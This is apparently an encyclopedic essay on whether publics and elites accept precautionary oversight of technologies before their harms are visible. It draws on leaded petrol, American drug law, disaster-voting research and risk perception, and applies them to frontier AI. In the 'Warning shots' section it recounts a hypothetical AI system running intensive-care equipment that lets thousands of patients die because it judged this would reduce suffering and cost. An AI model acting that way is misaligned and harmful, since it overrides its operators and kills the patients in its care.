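# Public acceptance of steering powerful technologies before their harms are visible

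## What it means to steer a technology before harm is visible

Precautionary oversight means rules or supervision that a government imposes on a technology because it might cause harm, before anyone has shown that it does. Whether the general public and elites accept such oversight, and for how long, is an old question in the politics of technology, and in 2026 it mainly concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Elites here are the legislators, officials, leading researchers and company heads who directly influence the decision. Leaded petrol is a useful first case because the warnings came early and its history is complete.

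In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane, and some died. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the deaths at seven, while a systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, puts them at five. Kovarik counts at least twelve more deaths at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales, the makers withdrew the fuel in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven to judge whether it endangered the public.

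In January 1926, the committee reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that its distribution and use were regulated. The committee admitted that it had studied few people over a short time. It wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body leads to chronic disease of a less obvious kind, and it asked that the research continue.

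In a speech in April 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By 1950 it was nearly universal. In 1979 the physician Herbert Needleman linked the lead in schoolchildren's milk teeth to poorer learning in class. The United States had removed the fuel from its market by 1986, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme, cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

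### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his explanation. Early on, when a society can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

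When companies began adding lead to petrol, physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, but nobody knew what small doses would do to a whole population over decades. According to Mielke, no one before the 1940s could measure lead in small enough quantities to find out.

A technology becomes harder to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other investments, habits and interests grow up around it until changing it means changing them too. He measured this by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory, estimated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year. Kovarik puts the profits at ten times that within a decade. Leaded petrol began to be phased out in the 1970s, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruined the catalytic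 converters that new American cars needed from 1975 to cut other pollutants. General Motors had already sold its share of the lead business in 1962. The control cost seems to have fallen partly because the interests behind the fuel had shifted.

The case also fits the dilemma less neatly than its fame suggests, because officials lacked power at the start too. A technology can be technically easy to change while no one has the authority to change it. Howell and colleagues had the record of the conference that led to the 1926 committee. At that conference, Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General could neither permit nor forbid leaded petrol, and could not even spend public money investigating it without a special act of Congress. Henderson said the legal protection would have existed if petrol had been a food.

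*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which all control is futile. It says industrial democracies have done well where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and where engineers can build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. Even in the familiar cases, control tends to lag and then catch up, which is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases.

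Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable. He favoured small units over large ones, short lead times, low fixed costs and several options open at once, so that a society could find a mistake quickly and still be able to undo it. Genus and Stirling think this advice is underused, but they say he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it. An account of early control also needs to address whether the public will accept it.

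### Three parts of acceptance

Acceptance can mean saying yes to a measure (support), ranking it above other issues (priority), or accepting its downsides, such as higher prices or delays (willingness to pay). A person can easily show one of these without the others. Suppose a pollster asks Joan, a bookkeeper in Ohio, whether the government should test the most capable AI systems before companies release them, and she says yes. Asked what will decide her vote, she names grocery prices, her health insurance and the state of the local schools, and would rank AI around twelfth. Then she learns that testing would mean waiting another year for software to automate her invoicing and paying twenty dollars a month more for it, and she decides she would rather have the software now.

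Joan's first answer was sincere, but it showed only that she supported the idea, not whether it would affect her vote or whether she would accept the burdens of a rule. A senator who praises a testing bill but never gives it a hearing is in much the same position, as is a company head who endorses oversight until it delays a product. The difference matters because a politician can safely ignore a view that doesn't change votes, and because a rule's burdens usually appear after people have praised it.

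### Which measure, and on what evidence

"Oversight" covers measures of very different severity. In rough order from mild to severe, with their nearest counterparts in the history of leaded petrol, they are:

| Measure | What it requires | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer tells officials or the public what the product is and what dangers it knows of | Henderson complained in 1925 that the developers had not properly warned the people who handled the additive |
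| Independent testing | Someone outside the developer's control examines the product and publishes the result | The US Bureau of Mines tested exhaust on animals, but under a contract that let General Motors control the release of results, so the test was not independent |
| Licensing | Nobody may sell the product without a permit, which carries conditions | The 1926 committee came close: sale at a specified composition, under state regulations |
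| Pause | Development or use stops until a stated condition is met | The makers halted sales in May 1925, and sales resumed after the committee reported |
| Ban | Nobody may make, sell or use the product, with no date for lifting the rule | New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales after the Bayway deaths |

The order is only rough, because a licence with impossible conditions is effectively a ban, and a short pause may be less of a burden than years of heavy testing. The measures also burden different people. Disclosure means some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment for the developer, while a ban keeps the product from everyone who wanted it.

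Evidence of harm also comes in degrees. The weakest is a forecast, like Henderson's speech of 1925. A laboratory finding is firmer. At the conference that year, a government physician reported that the dust in his exhaust-filled test chamber was 10 per cent lead. Next is the near miss, where the danger is real but luck prevents injury. Henderson read out a letter from a seller in West Virginia whose arms had several times been covered to the elbows in the concentrated fluid before he knew of any danger. Then comes diffuse damage, which is real injury spread so thinly that its victims cannot connect it with its source, as with the children in Needleman's study. The last degree is disaster, which is sudden and easy to trace. Harm is visible when ordinary people can see the damage and trace it to the technology. That usually takes a disaster, though diffuse damage can become visible once somebody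 has shown the public the connection.

These degrees need not come in order. With leaded petrol the disaster came first, when men at the Bayway plant breathed concentrated vapour. The open question was whether thin exhaust in the street was harmful, and the 1926 committee wrote that the accidents "threw no direct light" on it. The harm people had seen was therefore not the one that a rule on petrol sales would have been meant to prevent.

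Early motoring is a milder example. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) reported the view that dust was the main cause of feeling against the motor car in Britain. In Hansard (1906), the record of Parliament, the responsible minister described a stream of complaints from local bodies about dust. According to The Spectator's (1906) summary of its report, the royal commission on motor cars wanted motor taxes spent on improving the roads. This was a sensible response to the harm people could see, but it did not address any harm that exhaust fumes might later cause.

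A claim that the public "accepts oversight" is incomplete unless it specifies both the measure and the evidence. In the 1920s, Switzerland and Britain responded differently to leaded petrol while its long-term danger was still unproven. Hansard (1928) records that a British minister declined to act because there was "no definite evidence of injurious results", although one member had proposed only an interim warning to the public. Another member asked whether the minister knew that Switzerland had banned the additive in 1925. A poll that asks whether people favour regulating AI specifies neither the measure nor the evidence, so two people can answer yes without agreeing on either.

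### The precautionary principle

The usual justification for acting on fainter evidence is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, found in a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proving safety on the proponent of an activity. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats Rio as the weaker claim.

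People switch between the Rio and Wingspread versions of the precautionary principle without noticing. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, a university course page, gives the Rio wording and then explains it as putting the burden of proof on whoever takes the action, which is the Wingspread position. Article 191 of the European Union's treaties, which LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle* reproduces, bases environmental policy on "the precautionary principle" without specifying which version.

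The choice between the weak and strong forms would have made a large difference to leaded petrol. The weak form rules out the British minister's reasoning of 1928 but not that of the American committee, which allowed the fuel with regulations and further study, because the weak form requires action without specifying how severe it should be. Under the strong form, the makers would have had to show that decades of small doses did no harm. Nobody could measure those doses at the time, so the fuel would have been banned at least until the instruments improved. When the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol, in 1972, it took something like the weak position. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as not requiring "irrefutable evidence of harm".

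Henderson is worth quoting because he was right, but warnings that came true look better in hindsight, so his example should be treated with some caution. The European Environment Agency concedes that most cases in its studies of early warnings are "false negatives", where warnings existed and nobody acted. In a second volume, it set out to examine the opposite error, regulation that proved unnecessary. The principle's critics start from that opposite error.

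### AI and the four views

AI is a hard case in late 2026 because the evidence about its harms spans these degrees. Some incidents are on record, but the largest harms that people fear from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), such as humans losing control of it, are still forecasts. As with Bayway, it is disputable how much people can learn from a small accident about a much larger one of a different kind. AI also looks like the diffuse, weakly defined capability that the UCLA article counts among the hardest to manage. And firms are building AI into their work while its effects are still in dispute, so both halves of Collingridge's dilemma may apply at once.

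There are four competing views about what publics and elites will accept before a technology's harms are visible. The first is that oversight follows visible harm, so serious limits seldom come before a disaster. The second is that credible warnings can be enough, provided people trust those who give them and leaders act on them. The third is that early support is wide but weak, and most people withdraw it when they have to give something up or an organised opponent appears. The fourth is that early control is usually a mistake and public reluctance is reasonable, because rules written in ignorance tend to miss the real danger and give up real benefits.

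The views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Have societies ever accepted a burdensome limit because of a forecast, and if so, who persuaded them? Do people still support a measure once they learn what they would have to give up for it? Does an accident raise the priority of an issue for years or for a few weeks? Do officials and company heads who endorse early oversight stick to it once it begins to burden them? The fourth view also depends on whether the limits that societies did impose early prevented more harm than they caused, which is a question about results more than opinion.

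## The view that oversight follows visible harm

People who hold the first view can grant that warnings are often right and that much of the public believes them. They argue that governments still usually don't put serious limits on a technology until it has hurt people in a way that a short news story can explain. Legislatures face many more problems than they can take up, and they tend to pass over those that have not yet hurt anyone. Officials who act early anyway get little credit for it.

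### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a problem up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the chance of greater harm. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. This timing probably matters a good deal. Officials and companies often hear of a problem before the public does and can decide how to present it, but they learn of a mass poisoning when everyone else does.

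Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a given disaster will hold attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, lists conditions that give an event more force: a sudden onset, severe or widespread damage, and a description of the cause that narrows down the remedy. An event's force also depends on whether the problem sits in one policy area or spans several. An oil spill falls under a small set of agencies and laws, while an accident with a general-purpose AI system might fall to the regulators of banks, hospitals or telephone networks, depending on where the system was in use.

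The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described American policymaking as three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out. The politics stream contains the balance of parties, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When the three come together, a window opens, usually briefly, in which advocates can get their proposal adopted. Statistics about a problem are often not enough to open a window. Kingdon, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, wrote that problems "need a little push". A disaster can provide that push overnight, but it does not produce a proposal or change which party holds the majority.

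Kingdon's account helps explain why the Bayway deaths of 1924 led to so little oversight. The deaths drew a great deal of attention to leaded petrol, but there seems to have been no federal bill ready, and the policy window closed when sales resumed.

### How American drug law moved

Thirteen years after Bayway, Congress had still not replaced the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. By the early 1930s it was common knowledge in Washington that the act was obsolete, since it gave the government no authority to review a medicine before sale. Reformers brought a replacement, the Tugwell Bill, to Congress in 1933, but it deadlocked, according to USP, the organisation that sets quality standards for American medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibition of bad products, all of them legal, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's own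 history, the bill still languished for five years.

Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how a mass poisoning in 1937 ended the delay. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. No law required toxicity tests. It sent out 633 shipments, and in September and October the "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

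The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It contained none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and with the help of state and local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Mothers of the dead children wrote to President Roosevelt. He signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

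Many medicines had visibly injured people before the elixir did. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding patients for years, and that cinchophen, a remedy for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. Those injuries came one at a time over a long period. The elixir killed its victims within weeks, and the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison. So oversight may depend less on the amount of harm than on whether the harm happens all at once and has an identified cause.

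The deaths also led Congress to add the section on new drugs, the most precautionary part of the Act, to prevent another such tragedy. This section required makers to prove a drug was safe before selling it. That is strong evidence that oversight follows visible harm, since reformers had spent five years arguing for a stricter law and the requirement came only after the poisonings.

In 1962, Congress again tightened drug law after a disaster, though this one happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, used the 1938 Act to delay approval while she asked for more evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating the drug industry, at first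 mainly over its prices, already had a reform bill pending. Congress passed a version of it after the thalidomide story broke. Ballentine writes that "history repeated itself", and another version of the FDA's history notes that other public health bills also reached a president only after a medical disaster.

The best-known requirement of the 1962 amendments was that drug makers prove their drugs work. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and an existing safety rule had just protected the United States from it. The scandal led Congress to pass a bill that its sponsor had written largely to address other problems.

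The thalidomide case also shows that a law passed after one disaster can cover later products. The 1938 Act was a response to antifreeze in a liquid medicine, but it applied to every new drug, including those not yet invented. Americans therefore had precautionary oversight of thalidomide in 1960 because a different medicine had caused visible harm a generation earlier. A single AI disaster might have the same effect if the resulting law were general enough.

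### What voters reward

Bills stall before a disaster partly because of what voters do afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares two kinds of federal spending on floods, storms and earthquakes. Relief money goes out after the damage, mostly to people who have lost crops or property. Preparedness money is spent beforehand, on things like flood control and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

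The study covers nearly all of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election the researchers added up the relief, the preparedness spending and the disaster damage of the previous three years, and estimated this relation:

*Vote share of the president's party = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × its vote share last time + a county effect + a year effect*

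The county and year effects mean each county is compared with itself over time, after allowing for the national swing. Damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person, so an extra dollar counts for more where the amount was small.

The coefficient on relief, *b*, was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a head gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. The coefficient on preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error allows only a very small electoral reward. Averaged over the country, the president's party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

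Healy and Malhotra then estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because preparations such as levees keep working after that, they added the savings from later cycles, allowing for interest and wear, and arrived at about $15 for each dollar spent.

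Suppose a president has $291 million to allocate, about a dollar for every American at the time. If she spends it on relief, her party gains nearly 11,000 votes. If she spends it on preparedness, the country avoids about $2.1 billion of damage in the following election cycle and about $4.4 billion in the long run, but her party gains no detectable votes. A president who cared only about votes would therefore choose relief. Eleven thousand votes seldom decide a presidential election, though 537 votes in Florida decided the one in 2000. Some of the savings from preparedness will come after she leaves office, and the families whose houses stay dry will not know which flood they were spared, whereas a farmer with a relief cheque knows exactly what he received and roughly whom to thank.

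The saving in this example is probably somewhat too high. The $15 is an average, and the best projects may already have funding, so the next dollar would save less. Voters also do not ignore damage altogether. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied county election results from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what officials then did about it.

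The more important doubt is about why voters behave this way. The idea that they remember only the last few months found little support, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that were bigger or that began and ended within one president's term. They did reward relief that went directly to individuals, but gave no detectable credit for relief spent on collective tasks such as clearing debris. Part of what looks like indifference to prevention may therefore be a preference for direct payments. The two are difficult to separate because hardly any preparedness money went to individuals.

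A government may be able to make prevention popular, though the evidence is slight. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan their own protection with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

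Politicians would probably get even less reward for AI rules than for a levee. A successful testing requirement prevents accidents, but it leaves nothing a member of Congress can show voters. However, the study is about spending, and it supports only half of the first view. A safety law passed after a disaster is also prevention, since it aims to stop the next one, and the county results don't show that voters reward such laws.

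### Warning shots

People who worry about AI catastrophes usually call a hoped-for focusing event a "warning shot". AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) strictly defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. In everyday use, the term means any limited AI disaster that frightens governments into acting. The reasoning resembles the story of the elixir. Its proponents argue that loss of control over AI sounds like science fiction to most legislators, and will until something goes badly wrong on a smaller scale. Legislators will then pass in months laws they have put off for years.

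Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects this view. She objects to hoping for a disaster at all, but she mainly argues that a shock changes people's minds only if they already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly when it comes, and can see what should be done next. Otherwise, she says, they are startled for a while and then get used to it.

Her example is an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and lets several thousand patients die, having calculated that this would reduce suffering and cost. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers would offer explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators had established the cause, most people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the news. She concludes that campaigners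 have to teach the public about the danger beforehand, just as they would have to if no warning shot ever came.

Elmore leads an organisation that does this kind of teaching, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but it also agrees with what political scientists have found. In a later paper on ambiguity in policymaking, Birkland describes a focusing event as something that gives advocates more effective arguments, which implies that advocates must be there to make them. Campbell was one such advocate in 1937. He already wanted a stronger law, and he used the deaths to explain what the existing one lacked.

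Still, she may ask too much of the public. The mothers who wrote to Roosevelt did not need a theory of drug regulation to understand that a medicine should not kill a child. How much preparation people need seems to depend on how directly the rule addresses the accident. Once somebody had traced the cause of the deaths in Elmore's hospitals, most people would readily support strict rules for AI in intensive care. They would need much more explanation to see the deaths as a reason to limit the training of frontier systems in general. The Bayway deaths left the same gap between the accident and a broader rule, and nobody managed to close it at the time.

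An AI accident is also likely to be harder to trace than a poison. A chemist could find diethylene glycol in a bottle, but working out why an AI system acted as it did may take months and end in disagreement. The company that built the system will often hold most of the evidence.

### Disasters that changed little

The drug cases are limited as evidence because people remember them for the laws that followed. A researcher who starts from famous laws will find a disaster behind many of them, but will learn nothing about the disasters that led to no law. A fair test would start from disasters and count how many led to laws.

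Healy and Malhotra's data come close to such a test, because they include counties regardless of what happened afterwards. In 95 per cent of cases, a county had suffered at least one event causing at least $50,000 of damage in the three years before an election. Relief spending rose with damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Most disasters therefore brought money for repairs but no extra prevention. The comparison would miss a national law that applied to every county, so it does not rule out that the largest disasters have a different effect.

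In January 2005, experts in California called the poor state of the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64 per cent in favour, including majorities in counties that would gain little from it directly. Voters there accepted the cost because they had seen flooding harm people elsewhere.

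Concern about flood protection faded quickly in New Orleans itself. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but it is still very large for a city that had flooded three years before.

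Sometimes attention stays high but no law follows. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings in the United States as an example. Each shooting puts the subject back on the agenda, but when a subject is already bitterly contested, the opposing sides use the attention to promote their own accounts of the problem and block each other. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to arise as experience accumulates rather than after a single event.

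Rules on medical experiments in the United States followed public scandals. In 1964 Americans learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. According to AI Impacts, this led to hearings, lawsuits and review committees at more research hospitals. Federal legislation came in 1974, after the public had also learned that researchers had deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook and had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades at Tuskegee. The first scandal's influence is easy to miss, because it had not led to legislation by 1966 and the 1974 law might be credited entirely to Tuskegee.

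COVID-19 is the hardest case for those who expect warning shots to change policy. The pandemic killed millions of people and may have begun with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though its origin is still unsettled. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts found efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant change in policy. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that AI warning shots probably wouldn't change much either. An American executive order restricted federal funding for this virus research in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak and under a president whose party had taken up the laboratory theory. The order looks more like a product of Kingdon's politics stream than a response to the deaths.

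When a shock does produce a policy, the policy may be bad. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes, with little study of whether those programmes work. A shock can also draw resources away from other dangers. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the government prioritising terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

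The invasion of Iraq was a far more harmful example. In the 1990s, several people who later held senior posts under George W. Bush called for Saddam Hussein's removal, with little success. After the attacks of September 2001, the country was frightened and the president was willing to listen to them. Iraq had taken no part in the attacks, and the weapons that the administration gave as its reason for invading in 2003 turned out not to exist. In Kingdon's terms, the attacks opened a policy window like the one in 1938, with a proposal ready and people in place to push it.

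Visible harm can even lead to restrictions on a different technology. Mad cow disease spread in Britain because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal. It had no connection with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts lists it among the events that turned Europeans against them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries, supermarkets stopped selling the products, and national bans amounted to a de facto moratorium across the European Union.

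## The view that credible warnings can be enough

Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s also counts against the view that oversight follows visible harm, because nobody had shown that the crops themselves had injured anyone. People who think credible warnings can be enough find this less surprising than a history of disasters would suggest. They argue that people may accept limits on a technology because it frightens them in a particular way, someone they trust has warned them about it, they think it is wrong in itself, or they have had time to think about it with others.

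### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the risks of activities and technologies, work he summed up in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study several groups ranked thirty hazards, including swimming, smoking and nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and specialists in risk assessment put it twentieth. The specialists' rankings stayed close to the estimated number of deaths a year, but the League members' did not, although they too thought that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year.

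To find out what else people were judging, the researchers had them score each hazard on characteristics such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether its effects are delayed and whether science understands it. Many of these scores rise and fall together. A hazard that seems hard to control, for example, usually also seems able to kill many people at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scores with a few underlying ones, treats each score roughly like this:

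*Score of a hazard on a characteristic = a × its dread + b × its unfamiliarity + a remainder*

Each characteristic has its own numbers *a* and *b*, which are the same for every hazard. For "catastrophic", *a* is large and *b* is small, and the reverse is true for "new". Slovic's best-known map places 81 hazards by their scores on 18 characteristics. He used "dread risk" to mean a combination of lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" combines harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. Bicycles scored low on both, handguns were dreaded but familiar, and nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both.

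Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it, and that dread mattered more than any other factor. Unfamiliarity also affected how people interpreted an accident. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond the families, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can look like a sign of something much worse. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it brought tighter regulation and heavy costs for the whole industry. So a near miss may be enough to change policy if the technology is dreaded and unfamiliar.

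Neither factor counts deaths, so a technology can score high on both before it has killed anyone. But some of the dread of nuclear power, the standard example, may come from the atomic bomb. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved viewers partly because every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many adults remembered bombed cities. If the same is true of nuclear power, people who dreaded it were picturing harm they had already seen from a related technology.

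The two factors, dread and the unknown, are not always stable either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, and found that nine standard measures did not always group into these two factors.

AI probably ranks high on unfamiliarity because it is new, many of its effects may take years to appear, and its makers cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers. Its dread score would depend on whether people are thinking of human extinction, which is about as catastrophic and involuntary as a risk can be, or of something they choose to do, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. This placement is partly guesswork. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) uses Slovic's approach to compare the public with academic AI experts, but concentrates on how they weigh risks against benefits. *The Influence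 of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

AI's position could also shift without any change in the danger. *Perception Gaps* notes that, across many technologies, people tend to rate the ones they find useful as safer. As more people find AI useful at work, they may come to fear it less, but this need not reduce their support for rules. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that perceived benefit shaped people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it.

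### Warnings from a technology's makers

Courts usually exclude second-hand statements but often admit those that damaged the speaker's own interests, since people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found a similar pattern in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). The researchers gave participants arguments about the powers of the courts and attributed each argument to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal changed few minds when he argued for weaker courts but was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

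A technology's makers are in a good position to give this kind of testimony, because they know the product well and have a reason to keep quiet. Henderson, who warned about leaded petrol, was an outsider, and the makers defended the fuel. If Midgley had given Henderson's speech in 1925, the committee would have found it harder to set aside. AI's makers have joined in the warnings about it. Most prominently, leading scientists and chief executives signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

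Critics read such statements as marketing, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe a common charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and suits technology companies. A large firm may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

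So the dispute is mostly about what the speaker's interest is. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review from a research centre on AI policy, reports only low to moderate trust in technology companies. Their warnings can still persuade, as Walster's criminal did although few people trusted him, but listeners have to see that the speaker stands to lose something. A chief executive who describes a danger and then releases the next model on schedule gives them little reason to believe that. Asking for a specific rule that would delay the model would be better evidence.

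Even a warning that people believe may not lead to restraint. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) compares today's AI warnings with the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs. They had special knowledge, and their letter helped persuade the government to act before anyone had seen the harm. But they asked for faster experiments, because they feared that Germany would build such bombs first, and the eventual result was the Manhattan Project. A warning about AI could likewise lead a government to speed up development if it fears a rival's AI more than its own.

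*Technology and Society* argues that there have been so many warnings since 1945 that people risk becoming numb to them. Experts also often disagree in public. For instance, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes two of that year's best-known warnings, which predicted that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. People who can't judge the arguments have to decide whom to believe, and may reasonably decide to wait.

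### Moral lines

Some people do not need a forecast of damage to reject a technology. Human cloning is the usual example. Someone who thinks it is wrong to manufacture a copy of a person will not change her mind if the procedure becomes safe.

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin looked for this attitude in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016). In their survey, 64 per cent of respondents opposed genetically modified food. Of these, 71 per cent, or about 45 per cent of all respondents, agreed that it should be illegal whatever the risks and benefits. Edward Royzman and colleagues disputed the finding in 2020, arguing that many people who give this answer are still thinking about consequences and don't believe an interviewer who asks them to imagine that the food is safe.

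The disagreement matters because a real moral objection should survive a rise in cost. Someone who wants AI tested in case it is dangerous may drop the demand after learning the price, or after several years without an accident, but someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a human being has no such reason to reconsider. Moral objections may therefore make people willing to pay, which is the hardest part of acceptance to get.

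The weakness of bans based on moral revulsion is that they need an act people can recognise. Most people can picture a weapon that picks its own human targets, or software that produces sexual images of children, and can say at once that it should be forbidden. Someone watching a larger language model being trained would see only a building full of computers. Some people do think it wrong in itself to create a mind more capable than ours, but for most the case for limiting frontier AI depends on a forecast of what it might later do. Disgust is also an unreliable guide to danger, since the exhaust from leaded petrol was harmful but disgusted hardly anyone.

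### Deliberation before harm

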